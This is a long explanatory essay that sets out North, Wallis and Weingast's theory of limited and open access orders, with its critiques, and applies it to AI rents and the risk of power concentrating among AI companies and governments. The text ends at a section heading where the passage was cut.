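# Limited Access Orders and AI Rents: North, Wallis and Weingast's Theory Applied to the Concentration of Power

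## How limited access orders keep the peace by sharing rents

A limited access order is a society that limits violence by reserving valuable economic and political positions for a small group of powerful people. Douglass North, who shared the 1993 Nobel Prize in economics, developed the idea with John Wallis, an economic historian, and Barry Weingast, a political scientist. They sketched it in *A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History* (2006) and set it out at length in *Violence and Social Orders* (2009). They call such a society a natural state, because nearly every society of more than a few hundred people has taken this form over the past ten thousand years. They counted about 25 countries, with 15 percent of the world's population, that had moved on to an open access order, in which almost anyone may form a business or a political party.

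North, Wallis and Weingast offer a conceptual framework, not a formal model, and they use history to illustrate it without claiming that their cases test it conclusively. At its core is an argument about incentives, which starts from an objection to how social scientists usually picture the state. The sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its monopoly on the legitimate use of violence. Many economists, including North in 1981, then took the monopoly as given and modelled the state as one person, such as a king who maximises his revenue. North, Wallis and Weingast object that this skips the hard question of how anyone came to hold the monopoly. In a natural state nobody holds it securely. Several people command armed followers, and a king is strong only while he heads a coalition that can beat its rivals, so the theory has to explain why such people ever stop fighting.

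### Rents and the people who receive them

In economics, a rent is income above what it takes to keep a person or an asset in its present use. North, Wallis and Weingast give the example of a worker who would take a job at $10 an hour but not at $9.99. If she earns $15, $5 of it is rent. Rents often exist because someone has shut competitors out. In the 2006 paper, North and colleagues describe a trader with the exclusive right to carry goods across his group's border. He earns more than he would if anyone could do it, and he stands to lose that extra income if the rulers who gave him the right fall from power. An AI rent is the same kind of income from controlling AI systems or scarce inputs to them, such as advanced chips.

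Rents can also arise without restrictions on competition, as when an inventor earns them until rivals copy the invention. Other societies therefore have rents too, but natural states differ in how far their rulers restrict competition to create rents, and in what those rents are for.

In this theory, an elite is a person or group with enough force, wealth or followers to be worth including in the ruling bargain. The dominant coalition is made up of the elites who share political power and privileges, and who lose income if they fight each other. Many of its members are not soldiers. In the earliest states, priests and politicians ran the networks that collected and redistributed output, and later coalitions included traders, judges and educators. Members without troops, such as bishops and merchants, still need ties to someone who has them in case the peace fails.

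### From restriction to peace

North, Wallis and Weingast begin with two specialists in violence who live near each other with no government above them. Whoever disarms first risks being killed by the other, so both stay armed and keep fighting. Suppose they instead divide the territory, and each recognises the other's right to the land, labour and trade on his side. People produce more when nobody is raiding them, so each specialist collects more in peace than in war. The extra income is a rent, which he receives only as long as he does not attack. If the rent is large enough, each can believe the other's promise of peace because he can see what the other would lose by breaking it. Both still need their weapons to balance each other and to intimidate their own clients, so the threat of violence is part of the arrangement that limits its use.

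In a footnote to the 2006 paper, North and colleagues concede that the stronger of the two would be better off winning and keeping everything if it could be sure of facing no new rival. But they add that another specialist in violence always turns up. Much of the argument depends on this assumption, because a faction that could win for good would have much less reason to share.

A real coalition has many more members and many more privileges to hand out. It decides who may own land, trade, lead worship, teach or run a court. North, Wallis and Weingast put the most stress on the right to form organisations that the state will support. A complex partnership or company needs an outsider to enforce its contracts. Without one, its members can rely only on agreements that each of them wants to keep at every moment, which rules out most large undertakings. The coalition enforces contracts only for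 elites, which protects its members from competition and makes them more productive. It can also discipline them, because a member who breaks with the coalition can lose the enforcement his organisation depends on.

The coalition restricts entry, which raises its members' incomes. Fighting would cut those incomes, and every member knows that the others face the same loss. Ordinary people take part mostly as clients of a patron, who protects them from other patrons' followers in return for payment or service. Although this system looks like corruption to a visitor from an open access order, and in a sense is, its privileges give armed people a reason to stay peaceful. For this reason, North, Wallis and colleagues (2007), in the World Bank working paper *Limited Access Orders in the Developing World*, expect elites and many non-elites to resist reforms that bring in competition all at once.

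A new member strengthens the coalition but also takes a share of the rents. If total rents do not grow, each existing member has less to lose from a breakdown, and threats to withdraw support are weaker. North, Wallis and Weingast infer that coalitions limit their own size. They see a similar tension over trade. More trade and specialisation give elites more output to tax, but often require the coalition to admit more people, who then compete the rents away.

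### The bargaining condition

How much does each faction need? Hall (2025), in *History in the Shadow of Violence*, a set of lecture slides, answers with a simple inequality. Let R be the total rent, s a faction's share of it, p the faction's chance of winning a fight, and c its cost of fighting, which includes both the military expense and the business it would lose. Written in shares, the faction keeps the peace if

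s·R ≥ p·R − c

The left side is what the faction gets from peace, and the right side is what it can expect from war. For example, if two factions, A and B, are equally strong, with R = 100, p = 0.5 and c = 15 for each, war is worth 50 − 15 = 35 to either of them. Each therefore needs at least 35, so any division that gives A between 35 and 65 keeps the peace.

If A grows stronger and its chance of winning rises to 0.8, war is worth 80 − 15 = 65 to A and 20 − 15 = 5 to B. Peace now requires that A get at least 65. An even split, which was safe before, gives A only 50 and therefore a reason to attack. An even split would still keep the peace if A's chance of winning had risen to no more than 0.65. The general lesson, which Hall calls the proportionality principle, is that rents must go to factions roughly in proportion to their capacity for violence. The match need not be exact, because the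 cost of fighting leaves some slack, here 15 points on either side.

A peaceful deal still exists after A's rise, since any share for A from 65 to 95 would satisfy both sides. The two war payoffs always add up to R minus both costs of fighting, here 70, so peace always leaves something to bargain over. A shift in power therefore cannot by itself explain a war between factions that agree on the odds and can redivide the rents freely. A bigger prize does not automatically make peace safer. If R doubles to 200 while c stays at 15, the safe range for A narrows to between 42.5 and 57.5 percent. The range keeps its old width only if the cost of fighting grows in proportion to the rents. North, Wallis and Weingast in effect suppose that it does, since they treat rents as something that violence destroys. Where a victor could capture the source of the rents intact, larger rents would make fighting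 more tempting.

So war must happen because something stops factions from redividing the rents in time. Hall lists several obstacles. Factions do not know each other's true strength. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.9 while B still thinks they are evenly matched, A demands at least 75 and B at least 35, which together exceed the 100 available. Privileges often belong to particular people and do not transfer easily. A group outside the coalition may have grown powerful but lack a recognised organisation through which to bargain. Elites also bind themselves to one another through marriages, hostages and joint ventures. These ties help keep the peace by making fighting more damaging to both sides, but they also obstruct a new bargain because nobody can rearrange them quickly when power shifts.

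The shocks can come from almost anything, including prices, harvests, new technology, a hostile neighbour or the death of a leader. North, Wallis and Weingast interpret the secessions of Biafra from Nigeria and Bangladesh from Pakistan, and the coups in Spain in 1936 and Chile in 1973, as failed renegotiations of this kind. They do not measure strength and shares in any of these cases, so the examples do little more than show how one would apply the theory.

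Some broader evidence suggests that political bargains tend to be short-lived. *The Violence Trap* (Cox, North and Weingast, 2019) argues that poor countries are stuck because opening up access is usually feasible only at a certain level of economic specialisation, which economies usually reach only after opening up. Hall reproduces the paper's data on 697 regimes in 162 countries since 1840. The median regime lasted eight years, compared with 60 among countries in the top tenth of income. This difference fits the theory, though it would also fit an account in which poverty itself makes governments fall.

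### Fragile, basic and mature natural states

Natural states differ enormously, and the authors sort them by the organisations they can support.

In a fragile natural state, every faction has its own means of violence, and a small change in circumstances can break up the coalition. North and colleagues named Haiti, Iraq, Afghanistan and Somalia as examples in 2007. Law in such a society tends to be simple. The Salic code of the early medieval Franks was largely a list of payments for offenses, such as 15 solidi (gold coins) for stealing a castrated pig and 600 for killing a count. A fixed payment gave families an alternative to a feud, and little more than that could be enforced.

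A basic natural state has a durable government, but hardly any other organisation lasts unless it is tied to that government. The 2007 examples include Cuba, North Korea and Burma, and in the communist countries of the twentieth century nearly every organisation was part of the ruling party. A basic state adds standing rules for the moments when a coalition is most likely to split, such as the succession of a leader or the division of spoils. North, Wallis and Weingast use the Roman Republic to show how such a rule works. After the Romans expelled their last king, two consuls took office each year and stepped down at the end of it. The rule held as long as senators believed they would act together against a consul who broke it. It failed once commanders such as Sulla and Julius Caesar could march into Rome with armies the Senate could not resist.

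In a mature natural state, elites can also run organisations outside the government, though they still need its permission. North and colleagues class most of Latin America, South Africa and India as mature natural states. Strong private organisations make the government's promises more believable, because they can punish it for breaking them. Elites can then take more disputes over their shares to a court or a legislature, and the coalition can adjust to a shock without breaking up. Some mature states also meet the doorstep conditions, which make a move to open access possible.

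These categories are ranges on a spectrum with no sharp borders, and countries move in both directions. The authors' clearest case of regression is Germany, which they place near open access in 1913 and much closer to a basic natural state under the Nazis, who forced independent organisations to tie themselves to the state.

### A formal model, and a disagreement

*The economics of the limited access order* (van Besouw, Ansink and van Bavel, 2015) models part of the theory mathematically. It divides a society into producers, who cannot fight, and violence specialists, who do not produce. All specialists are equally strong, and each chooses either to join the elite coalition or to stay outside it as a bandit (called a "warlord" in later versions of the paper). The elite sets a common tax on the production it controls. Bandits take everything they control, because they cannot count on being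 there next year. Producers anticipate how much will be taken and decide how hard to work accordingly.

With e elite members and w warlords, the elite controls this share of production:

ρ = θeᵐ / (θeᵐ + wᵐ)

Here θ, which is at least 1, measures how much better the elite fights because its members cooperate, and m, between 0 and 1, measures how much group size matters. A third parameter, α, also between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output responds to effort. If α is 0.5, one percent more effort raises output by half a percent.

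Two results follow. The elite's best tax rate is 1 − α: where output responds strongly to effort, heavy taxes drive producers to work less, and the elite holds back for its own sake. The number of warlords then follows from the fact that specialists switch sides until both occupations pay the same. An elite member's income is the tax rate times ρ times output, divided by e. A warlord's is the remaining share of output, divided by w. Setting the two equal, and leaving aside quarrels inside the coalition, gives

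e/w = [(1 − α)θ]^(1/(1 − m))

But a lower tax makes belonging to the elite less attractive. The figures below are illustrative, calculated from these formulas with θ = 2 and m = 0.5.

| α | Elite tax rate | Elite members per warlord | Production the elite controls | Output taken by both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 2.25 | 75% | 81% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 1.00 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.25 | 50% | 63% |

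The tax rate falls by two thirds from the first row to the last, but the share of output that producers lose falls by less than a quarter, from 81 to 63 percent. This is because the warlords' part of that loss doubles from 25 to 50 percent of output. In the published version, *The economics of violence in natural states* (2016), van Besouw and colleagues conclude that producers do comparatively well only when output responds strongly to effort, the elite cooperates well, and greater numbers are not too much of an advantage in a conflict, so that a small coalition can still control much of the economy.

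Van Besouw and colleagues state their disagreement with the book most plainly in a working-paper version from June 2016, where they write that North, Wallis and Weingast assume every violence specialist wants to join the coalition and treat warlords as a symptom of temporary instability. In van Besouw and colleagues' model, joining is a choice that may not be worthwhile, and a sizeable group of warlords is a normal part of a natural state in equilibrium. The 2015 version also includes a contest inside the coalition, in which each member spends more on fighting the others as the tax income at stake rises. This is nearly the opposite of the book's claim that rents restrain their recipients. As with the narrowing range in the bargaining example, the cause is that the prize grows while fighting over it becomes no more destructive.

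The model leaves out much of what the book is about, including patronage networks and limits on who may form an organisation. All its specialists are equally strong, so no faction can gain on another, and the model cannot test the claim that shares of rents must follow power. It does challenge an earlier assumption in the argument, that a place in the coalition is worth more to an armed leader than whatever he could seize by staying out.

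## Open access orders, the transition to them, and objections to the theory

In an open access order no private person commands an army, so the government does not have to grant privileges to keep the peace. Elected politicians control the state's military. But a party that wins office could use the army against its opponents and refuse to leave. North, Wallis and Weingast spend much of their writing on open orders trying to explain why this seldom happens.

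North, Wallis and Weingast's explanation relies mostly on organisations. In an open access order, anyone who meets a few general requirements may register a company, a union or a party, and the courts will enforce its contracts. The United States had roughly 200 business incorporations between 1776 and 1800. In 1997 it had 4.7 million corporations, and one business of some kind for every 13 people. Few of these organisations exist for political reasons, but each has members, money and a way of making decisions. Its members can therefore use it against a government that threatens them, which a citizen can hardly do alone.

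In their 2006 paper, North and colleagues add that citizens must broadly agree on what counts as a breach of the constitution. Each citizen can then expect the others to withdraw support from a ruler who commits one. A working constitution also limits what an election can decide. A losing party keeps its property and can run again, so it has less to gain from fighting.

Politicians in an open order want to hand out rents as much as politicians anywhere, but high profits attract new firms, which compete those profits away. The economist Joseph Schumpeter called this process creative destruction, because companies compete mainly by introducing products and methods that make the old ones obsolete. A government cannot hold a coalition together for long with rents that keep disappearing. It also has fewer favours to withdraw, because schooling, unemployment insurance and similar benefits go to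 everyone who qualifies. Such impersonal rules are hard to administer. North, Wallis and Weingast note that corrupt officials in India have sold ration cards to the highest bidder.

### How an open order could close

North, Wallis and Weingast think that economic and political openness support each other, an idea they call the double balance. An open economy keeps producing groups with their own money and interests, and opposition parties can draw on these groups for support. Competing parties have a reason to expose a government that reserves markets for its friends. Reserving markets also drives away capital and skilled workers, so the economy shrinks and tax revenue falls, which gives the opposition something to campaign on.

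The same reasoning implies ways an open order could close. North and colleagues write that elites who hold concentrated rents can undermine political competition, and that political control over entry undermines economic competition. They also expect most open orders to fail if the state cannot suppress private violence. They do not say how concentrated rents would have to be to undermine political competition, so that warning is hard to apply to a particular country.

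How much falling tax revenue restrains a government also depends on where the government gets its money. Four of the thirty richest countries in 2000 depended mainly on oil, and the three of these with democracy scores had the lowest scores in the group of thirty. A government with oil income can shut people out of the rest of the economy and lose little revenue.

### The three doorstep conditions

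Open access orders began as natural states, so the theory has to explain why a coalition that depends on excluding others would take the first steps toward open access. The doorstep conditions are arrangements that such a coalition may want for its own reasons but that can later serve everyone.

The first condition is the rule of law for elites. Powerful people quarrel about who owns what, and a coalition that cannot settle these quarrels breaks up. Natural states therefore appoint arbitrators, some of whom become courts. The condition holds when the courts' decisions bind elites and judges apply the law evenly to everyone of a given rank, though the law may still favour earls over merchants.

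The second is organisations that outlive their members, including the state. A partnership ends when a partner dies, while a corporation continues and must keep its promises under new managers. A ruler whose promises lapse when he dies cannot support such an organisation. Roman emperors named heirs in their wills, but their successors routinely ignored the wills and sometimes killed the heirs. Medieval kings often refused to pay their predecessors' debts. North and colleagues contrast this with Britain, where the state later made its promises to repay more believable by making the king and Parliament jointly liable for its debts.

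North, Wallis and Weingast consider the third condition, consolidated political control of the military, the hardest to reach. A faction without soldiers cannot defend its rents, so no faction wants to give its soldiers up. If one faction gained command of all the soldiers, it would most likely set up a tyranny. Factions will therefore accept a single army only if they agree on when its commanders may use force, and if merchants, banks and other unarmed elites are strong enough to punish misuse, for example by withholding money. The third condition thus depends on the first two. North and his coauthors judge that neither Britain nor France met it until some time in the eighteenth century.

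Once all three conditions hold, a merchant no longer needs a protector with soldiers. He can do business with strangers through an organization such as the Bank of England without knowing any of its bankers.

### From privileges to rights

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain the extension of political rights as a concession that elites make under the threat of revolution. North, Wallis and Weingast doubt that elites give anything up, and look instead for what elites gain by extending rights. A personal privilege lasts only as long as its holder has influence. If every member of the elite has the same right to form a company, nobody has to bargain for it again each time the coalition shifts. Elites may then gain from admitting others, since they can safely make contracts with more people when more people have access to the courts.

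Entry lowers profits, so elites who lose more from competition than they gain from trade should resist it. The 2006 paper's best explanation of why they might still allow it comes from Massachusetts. In the 1810s the state taxed bank capital, intending to limit the number of banks. It soon found that the tax brought in more than the dividends on its stock in the banks it was protecting, so it sold the stock and let anyone open a bank, although nobody had set out to create open access. By the early 1830s the tax supplied over half the state's revenue, and Massachusetts had more banks than any other state.

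The authors suggest other routes, including military competition with other countries, but leave it to later research to trace them in detail. They also think that reaching the doorstep doesn't guarantee a transition to open access. Classical Athens, the Roman Republic and the city-states of Renaissance Italy all seem to have reached it without making the transition.

Where the transition to open access happened, it took about fifty years. North, Wallis and Weingast date it to between 1800 and 1850 in Britain and the United States, and say France completed it in 1880. Legislators could move quickly because the corporation already existed and they only had to stop treating it as a favour. Britain made this change in 1844, when it began allowing groups to form a company by filing papers at a government office.

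### The East India Company's monopoly

The economic historian Dan Bogart traces one privilege through this whole period in *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England, 1600–1813* (2015). On 31 December 1600, Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants a fifteen-year monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. The Crown received customs duties on their imports and, at times, loans.

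The merchants' right depended on the monarch keeping his word. James I licensed a rival voyage in 1604, and Charles I licensed a rival association in 1635. In 1640 Charles, desperate for money, took the Company's pepper on credit and sold it at once for cash.

After the Revolution of 1688 Parliament took over the bargaining. The Company offered to lend the government £700,000 at 4 percent interest to keep its monopoly. In 1698 Parliament instead chartered a new company, whose subscribers lent £2 million at 8 percent. The two companies competed for some years and had fully merged by 1709. In return for the settlement, they lent the government a further £1.2 million without interest, which lowered the rate on the whole £3.2 million to 5 percent. In 1730 the united company paid £200,000 and accepted 4 percent in return for an extension of its monopoly, and in 1744 it lent another £1 million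 at 3 percent for a further extension.

Parliament chartered no further rival after the merger, which fits the claim that a perpetual state makes more reliable promises than a king does. But Parliament was protecting a monopoly, which lasted another century, so secure rights for elites can entrench a privilege as well as open it to others.

The Company's bargaining position weakened after it conquered Bengal. In 1767 it agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year, and by 1773 it needed a government loan of £1.4 million to survive. In 1793 Parliament required it to set aside 3,000 tons of shipping a year for other merchants' goods. In 1813, after petitions from manufacturers and from ports outside London, Parliament opened the trade with India to other British merchants. The Company kept its monopolies on tea and on trade with China until an act of 1833 ended them.

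In this case, a state sold a privilege, repeatedly changed its price and finally withdrew it. The case is weaker evidence for the theory's claims about violence. The Company had an army in India, but governments in London valued it because it could lend them money, and nobody feared that it would march on Parliament.

### The evidence from growth

Besides discussing historical cases, North, Wallis and Weingast compare growth in rich and poor countries, using data on 184 countries from 1950 to 2004. They find that poor countries grew faster than rich ones in good years, so faster growth in those years does not explain why rich countries are rich.

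| Income per person in 2000 | Years without a fall in income | Average growth in those years | Average fall in other years | Business organisations per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300–2,000 | 56% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 2.8 |
| $2,000–5,000 | 66% | 5.4% | 4.8% | 4.5 |
| $5,000–10,000 | 73% | 5.3% | 4.6% | 16.7 |
| $10,000–15,000 | 71% | 5.3% | 4.1% | 21.2 |
| $15,000–20,000 | 76% | 5.6% | 4.3% | 26.9 |
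| Over $20,000, without oil states | 84% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 63.6 (with oil states) |

The poorest economies shrank in 44 percent of years and the rich ones in 16 percent. Weighting growth rates in good and bad years by how often those years occurred gives average growth of about 0.6 percent a year for the poorest group and 2.9 percent for the richest. If the poorest had kept their growth rate in good years but shrunk as rarely and as mildly as the rich, they would have averaged about 4.1 percent. On these figures, avoiding downturns matters more than growing quickly, as one would expect if natural states periodically break down over the division of rents.

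However, the authors sorted countries by income in 2000, near the end of the period. A country whose economy had often shrunk was more likely to be poor by then for that reason alone, whatever its political order. They also did not measure access separately from wealth, so the figures cannot be used to separate the effects of closed politics from those of war, dependence on a single export or other causes of instability. Nobody has annual income data for the centuries before 1800, and the authors call their account of growth in that period an assertion.

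Correlations between democracy and wealth have a similar weakness. Acemoglu and colleagues found that the link appears not to be causal and probably reflects some third factor. North, Wallis and Weingast believe this factor is open access. That is possible, but the statistics do not show what the third factor is. If economic and political openness cause each other, as Cox and colleagues also hold, a simple correlation could not separate the two effects.

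### Are there really two types?

North and colleagues say that limited and open orders are discontinuously different, with a "missing middle" between them. The figures in the table only partly support such a sharp division. The number of business organisations per person more than doubles at the top income level, but the share of years without a fall in income rises fairly steadily from the poorest group to the richest.

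Individual countries are also hard to classify. Singapore was the seventh richest country in 2000 but ranked 109th for democracy. The 2006 paper says in one passage that Taiwan and South Korea are still on the verge of the transition or in the middle of it, and in the next that they appear to have made it. The 2009 book says they had not completed it.

North, Wallis and Weingast can reply that the two types of society differ in how they keep order. Elections work differently where anyone may found a party, even if the written rules are identical. A country may also take decades to move from one type to the other, so a few intermediate cases are unsurprising. This is a reasonable defence of the two types as ideal cases. It gives less support to the stronger claim that there is a gap between real countries, because any country found in the middle can be classed as a mature natural state or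 as in transition.

### Is the open order an idealised market?

Gray (2015), in *Access Orders and the 'New' New Institutional Economics of Development*, objects that the theory still judges the real world against a competitive market without rents. North, Wallis and Weingast present their work as a break with conventional economics, but Gray argues that their open access order retains the conventional ideal. She also argues that they neglect how controlling violence affects people's rights and freedom, a serious omission because a coalition can keep the peace by oppressing everyone outside it.

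North, Wallis and Weingast have a fair answer on rents. They say that every open order has some rent-seeking, and they prefer Schumpeter's world of large, innovative firms to the textbook market of many tiny ones. Their case depends on competition eroding rents before anyone can build a lasting coalition on them. Gray's objection still has some force, because they give no figures for how long rents last in open orders or how often firms use them to obtain political protection.

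### Is the account of development incomplete?

Van Bavel, Ansink and van Besouw (2016), in *Understanding the economics of limited access orders*, accept the general framework but think it leaves out production. They built their model of elites and warlords to fill this gap.

Van Bavel and colleagues also find the book's account of organisations one-sided because it concentrates on those that depend on the state. They add a second kind, which people build from below. A craft guild founded and policed by its own members would be an example. Because they include these organisations, they date the relevant developments earlier than the book does. If they are right, access could widen without elites first extending their own privileges to others.

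The book's theory allows for this, since it recognises organisations that hold together without an outside enforcer, as a self-policing guild could. But its account of the transition is mainly about elites and gives such groups little part. The criticism therefore calls for more revision to the book's historical account than to its theory.

### Could the distribution of power explain it all?

Gray contrasts the theory with a rival, political settlements theory, associated with the economist Mushtaq Khan. A political settlement is a distribution of power among groups, together with institutions that give each group benefits roughly in line with its power. Power here means the ability to hold out in a conflict, which can come from money, numbers or good organisation as well as weapons. When a group becomes stronger, it presses for new rules or ignores the old ones. Political settlements theory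 applies this account to rich and poor countries alike, so it doesn't need to divide societies into two orders.

The East India Company's history fits this account easily. By 1813 manufacturers and provincial merchants had become stronger, the Company had become dependent on the government, and the rules changed accordingly. This explanation does not require a move from one social order to another.

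The two approaches are close enough that Khan wrote the chapter on Bangladesh in *In the Shadow of Violence*, a later volume edited by North, Wallis and colleagues. They differ most over what happens after access opens. If institutions simply follow power, a group that becomes dominant in an open order should be able to close it again. North, Wallis and Weingast expect the group to meet resistance from thousands of organisations that depend on general rules. The long survival of open access in North America and western Europe supports their view, although a defender of political settlements could answer that power in those countries has stayed widely spread. Deciding between the theories would require measuring a group's power before seeing what it obtains, and neither theory supplies an agreed way to do that.

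## How the theory is applied to AI rents and political power

AI rents are the extra income from controlling AI systems or scarce inputs to them. They can come from a temporary lead over rivals, hardware that is hard to copy, or official permission to operate. The theory of limited access orders fits some of these rents much better than others, depending on what keeps competitors out.

A company that releases the best model can charge a high price until its rivals catch up and competition shrinks its margins. AI policy analyst Dean Ball puts this window at a few months, in remarks that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. Companies count on those months to recover their training costs, and investors would not pay for the next model without that income, so part of it is a rent only in the short term. Like any inventor's rent, this rent does not depend on a ruler shutting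 anyone out.

Scarce inputs produce longer-lasting rents. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 92 percent of the world's advanced processors. A single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print them. Both companies earn rents because their work is extremely hard to copy, and they would probably keep earning them after a change of government. These rents become political once a government decides who may buy the processors or the machines.

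Official permission is the only source of AI rents that plainly matches the theory. In June 2026 the US government let the AI company Anthropic release its model Mythos 5 only to selected American companies and agencies, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Ball, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), argues that an executive order issued that month in effect created a licensing system for the most capable models. Officials create such a rent by keeping others out, and the holder loses it if those officials change their minds or lose power.

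The company that earns the rent need not be the one that built the model. Limiting who can buy access reduces the developer's sales, and Ball points out that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred approved firms. The approved customers gain because they can use a tool that their competitors cannot buy. The developer gains only if the licensing system also holds back other developers.

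### From AI income to a closed coalition

The argument that AI could produce a limited access order starts with concentration. Training a leading model is very expensive, but one model can serve customers in almost every industry and country. A few companies might therefore collect income that used to go to many firms and their workers.

These companies and the government come to need each other. The government wants AI for its armed forces, its intelligence agencies and economic growth. The companies want permission to sell, plenty of electricity, light regulation and protection from foreign competitors. An analysis on the legal site Just Security describes this dependence in the American licensing procedure. The procedure could give officials control of the market indefinitely, but only if the industry cooperates. The government's partners may receive privileged access to models.

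Both sides may then benefit from excluding rivals. Officials can more easily supervise and reward a few companies, and each of those companies earns more. The arrangement becomes harder to undo as the companies spend some of their income on keeping friendly politicians in office and the politicians come to depend on the companies for revenue and military capability. By then, both sides would lose something they rely on if they let in competitors.

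Any of these steps could fail. If rivals catch up within months, the income will not stay concentrated for long. It is also unclear why a government would want fewer suppliers, since a sole supplier could charge it more than several competing ones could. Secrecy might be a reason, because officials can vet a few companies more thoroughly than many.

The bargain also cannot become durable unless each side believes the other's promises. In an interview with the magazine *Le Grand Continent*, the political scientist Henry Farrell says that American law firms that made deals with the Trump administration soon faced demands they did not think they had agreed to, and that other firms chose to fight in court. Companies have less reason to trade their independence for a privilege if the government keeps reopening its bargains.

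### Who uses the theory by name

*Limited Access Orders*, an entry in Edo Segal's online encyclopedia Orange Pill Wiki, explicitly applies the theory to AI. Segal wrote at least part of the project with an AI model. He signs his remarks in a companion work, *Douglass North*, jointly with "Opus 4.6", a version of Anthropic's Claude.

The entry treats the leading AI laboratories as an emerging dominant coalition. Segal points to the cost of training, the shortage of specialised engineers, and the tendency of services with more users to collect more data and improve faster. He recommends antitrust enforcement, open-source requirements, rules that make it easier to switch between systems, and public funding for research.

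An antitrust lawyer would find most of this familiar, and Segal credits antitrust scholars such as Lina Khan and Tim Wu. His account leaves out violence, which is central to the theory. Nobody in it would start fighting if the rents disappeared, and the laboratories he groups together compete for customers and staff. Economists already call a market with a few very profitable sellers an oligopoly. To call it a limited access order, Segal would have to show that the profits hold together people who could otherwise threaten the peace. The entry is evidence of little more than that someone has applied the theory to AI.

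Farrell comes closer to the theory, though he does not name it in the interview. He thinks that fear and self-interest, more than ideology, hold technology executives and the Trump administration together. The executives want a part in whatever deals are under way and fear what happens to companies outside the inner group. He compares the administration to the court of Louis XIV, where barons competed for the king's favours. Such a system of personal privileges resembles a natural state more than Segal's concentrated market does. *Violence and Social Orders* is on the reading list for a conversation with Farrell about AI on the podcast *Virtual Sentiments* (2026), and *From Firms to Computation* (2025), a paper on AI governance, lists it as a reference, but neither listing by itself shows that the theory was applied.

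The political economist Andy Hall draws on a different part of the same tradition. In a passage in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI and Constitutions, from My Hoover Institution Colleague Andy Hall* (2026), he recommends research by North and Weingast, among others, as a guide to restraining powerful AI companies. He distinguishes three kinds of AI dictatorship: rule by the company, by the government or by the AI itself. A limited access order would be a fourth possibility, in which companies and officials share power because neither can rule without the other.

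### Similar conclusions by other routes

Several writers have their own reasons for expecting AI to concentrate power. Cohen (2025) works from the idea of oligarchy and argues that very rich technology owners are rebuilding financial and government institutions to control them more directly. Cohen sees the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) as one of these oligarchic projects.

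Carvalho begins by contrasting AI with industrial machines, which replaced physical work and moved people into jobs that required more thought. AI replaces the thinking. One system can do many kinds of it, and a company can sell that system anywhere. AI also has obvious military uses. Carvalho expects governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals to give the industry its own, more favourable laws. AI companies would then absorb much of the rest of the economy, including energy and logistics, and worries about security would lead the state to bring them into its security apparatus. The companies could then punish a country or firm they disliked by cutting off its access to AI.

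Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very bad consequences, and he accepts that it depends on how well the leading companies can keep competitors away. He also describes a danger that does not depend on their ability to do so. Owners of capital have always needed workers, and states have needed large populations for their armies. Once AI and robots can do this work, elites have a reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to pay for a basic income. This goes further than the theory of limited access orders because Carvalho's elites could do without everyone else, whereas a lord in a natural state may keep his peasants poor but still lives off their work.

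His first remedy is to change competition policy. Regulators now focus on whether a company harms consumers, and he wants them to limit how much of the economy it controls. He also suggests choosing some legislators and minor officials by lot, and wants rich countries outside the United States to build their own AI systems. These proposals suit the danger he describes, because a company cannot spend years cultivating a future legislator if nobody knows who will be chosen, and customers could turn to another country's AI if their first supplier cut them off. But he relies on governments to restrain an industry that he expects them to favour, so he wants them to act before the interests behind it have fully formed.

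In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies look after people because people earn money for them and can affect whether they stay in power. They expect a government that relies on AI revenue to behave like one that relies on oil revenue, which gains little by educating its citizens. The rents would go to AI laboratories, to the states that tax them, and to owners of land, energy, chips and robots.

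Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse is taking hold if corporate taxes began to supply as large a share of government revenue as oil does in Norway or Saudi Arabia. Oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

However, Drago and Laine's own examples show that rulers with similar rents can treat people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman reduced child deaths from 159 to 9 per thousand births. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, find that autocrats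 who face a credible threat of revolt tend to build welfare states. Norway, by contrast, did well because it was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with relatively strong democracies did not.

The last finding is reassuring for the United States, which was a democracy long before its companies earned anything from AI. Drago and Laine reply that AI would remove protections that oil leaves in place. Oil eventually runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, and they still need people to run the army and the bureaucracy. AI does not run out, and it could replace those people.

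In *Tearing at the Seams*, Moritz von Knebel (2026) reviews research on why elites agreed to share power. He finds support for three explanations. Elites needed citizens to fight in mass armies, and most European laws on universal suffrage date from around the time of major wars. Elites also needed educated workers, and as inequality fell, they had less to fear from voters who wanted redistribution. Advanced AI could weaken all three reasons. Von Knebel adds that AI could help dictators process information, protect them from coups, and give an advantage to whoever is least careful about using it.

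Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, because countries with heavily armed citizens have not been much more democratic than others. If he is right, drones that make revolt hopeless would do less damage to democracy than the loss of workers' bargaining power. He also reports that elites accept democracy more readily when they can move their wealth out of reach of high taxes, and resist it when their wealth is fixed in place, as oil is. AI wealth is only partly mobile, because a company can quickly copy a model to another country but cannot move a data centre.

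North, Wallis and Weingast ask which powerful people a ruler must satisfy to keep the peace. Carvalho, Drago and Laine, and von Knebel are more concerned with whether rulers will still need ordinary people. An AI economy could fail ordinary people while its elites kept sharing rents among themselves.

### If machines do the fighting

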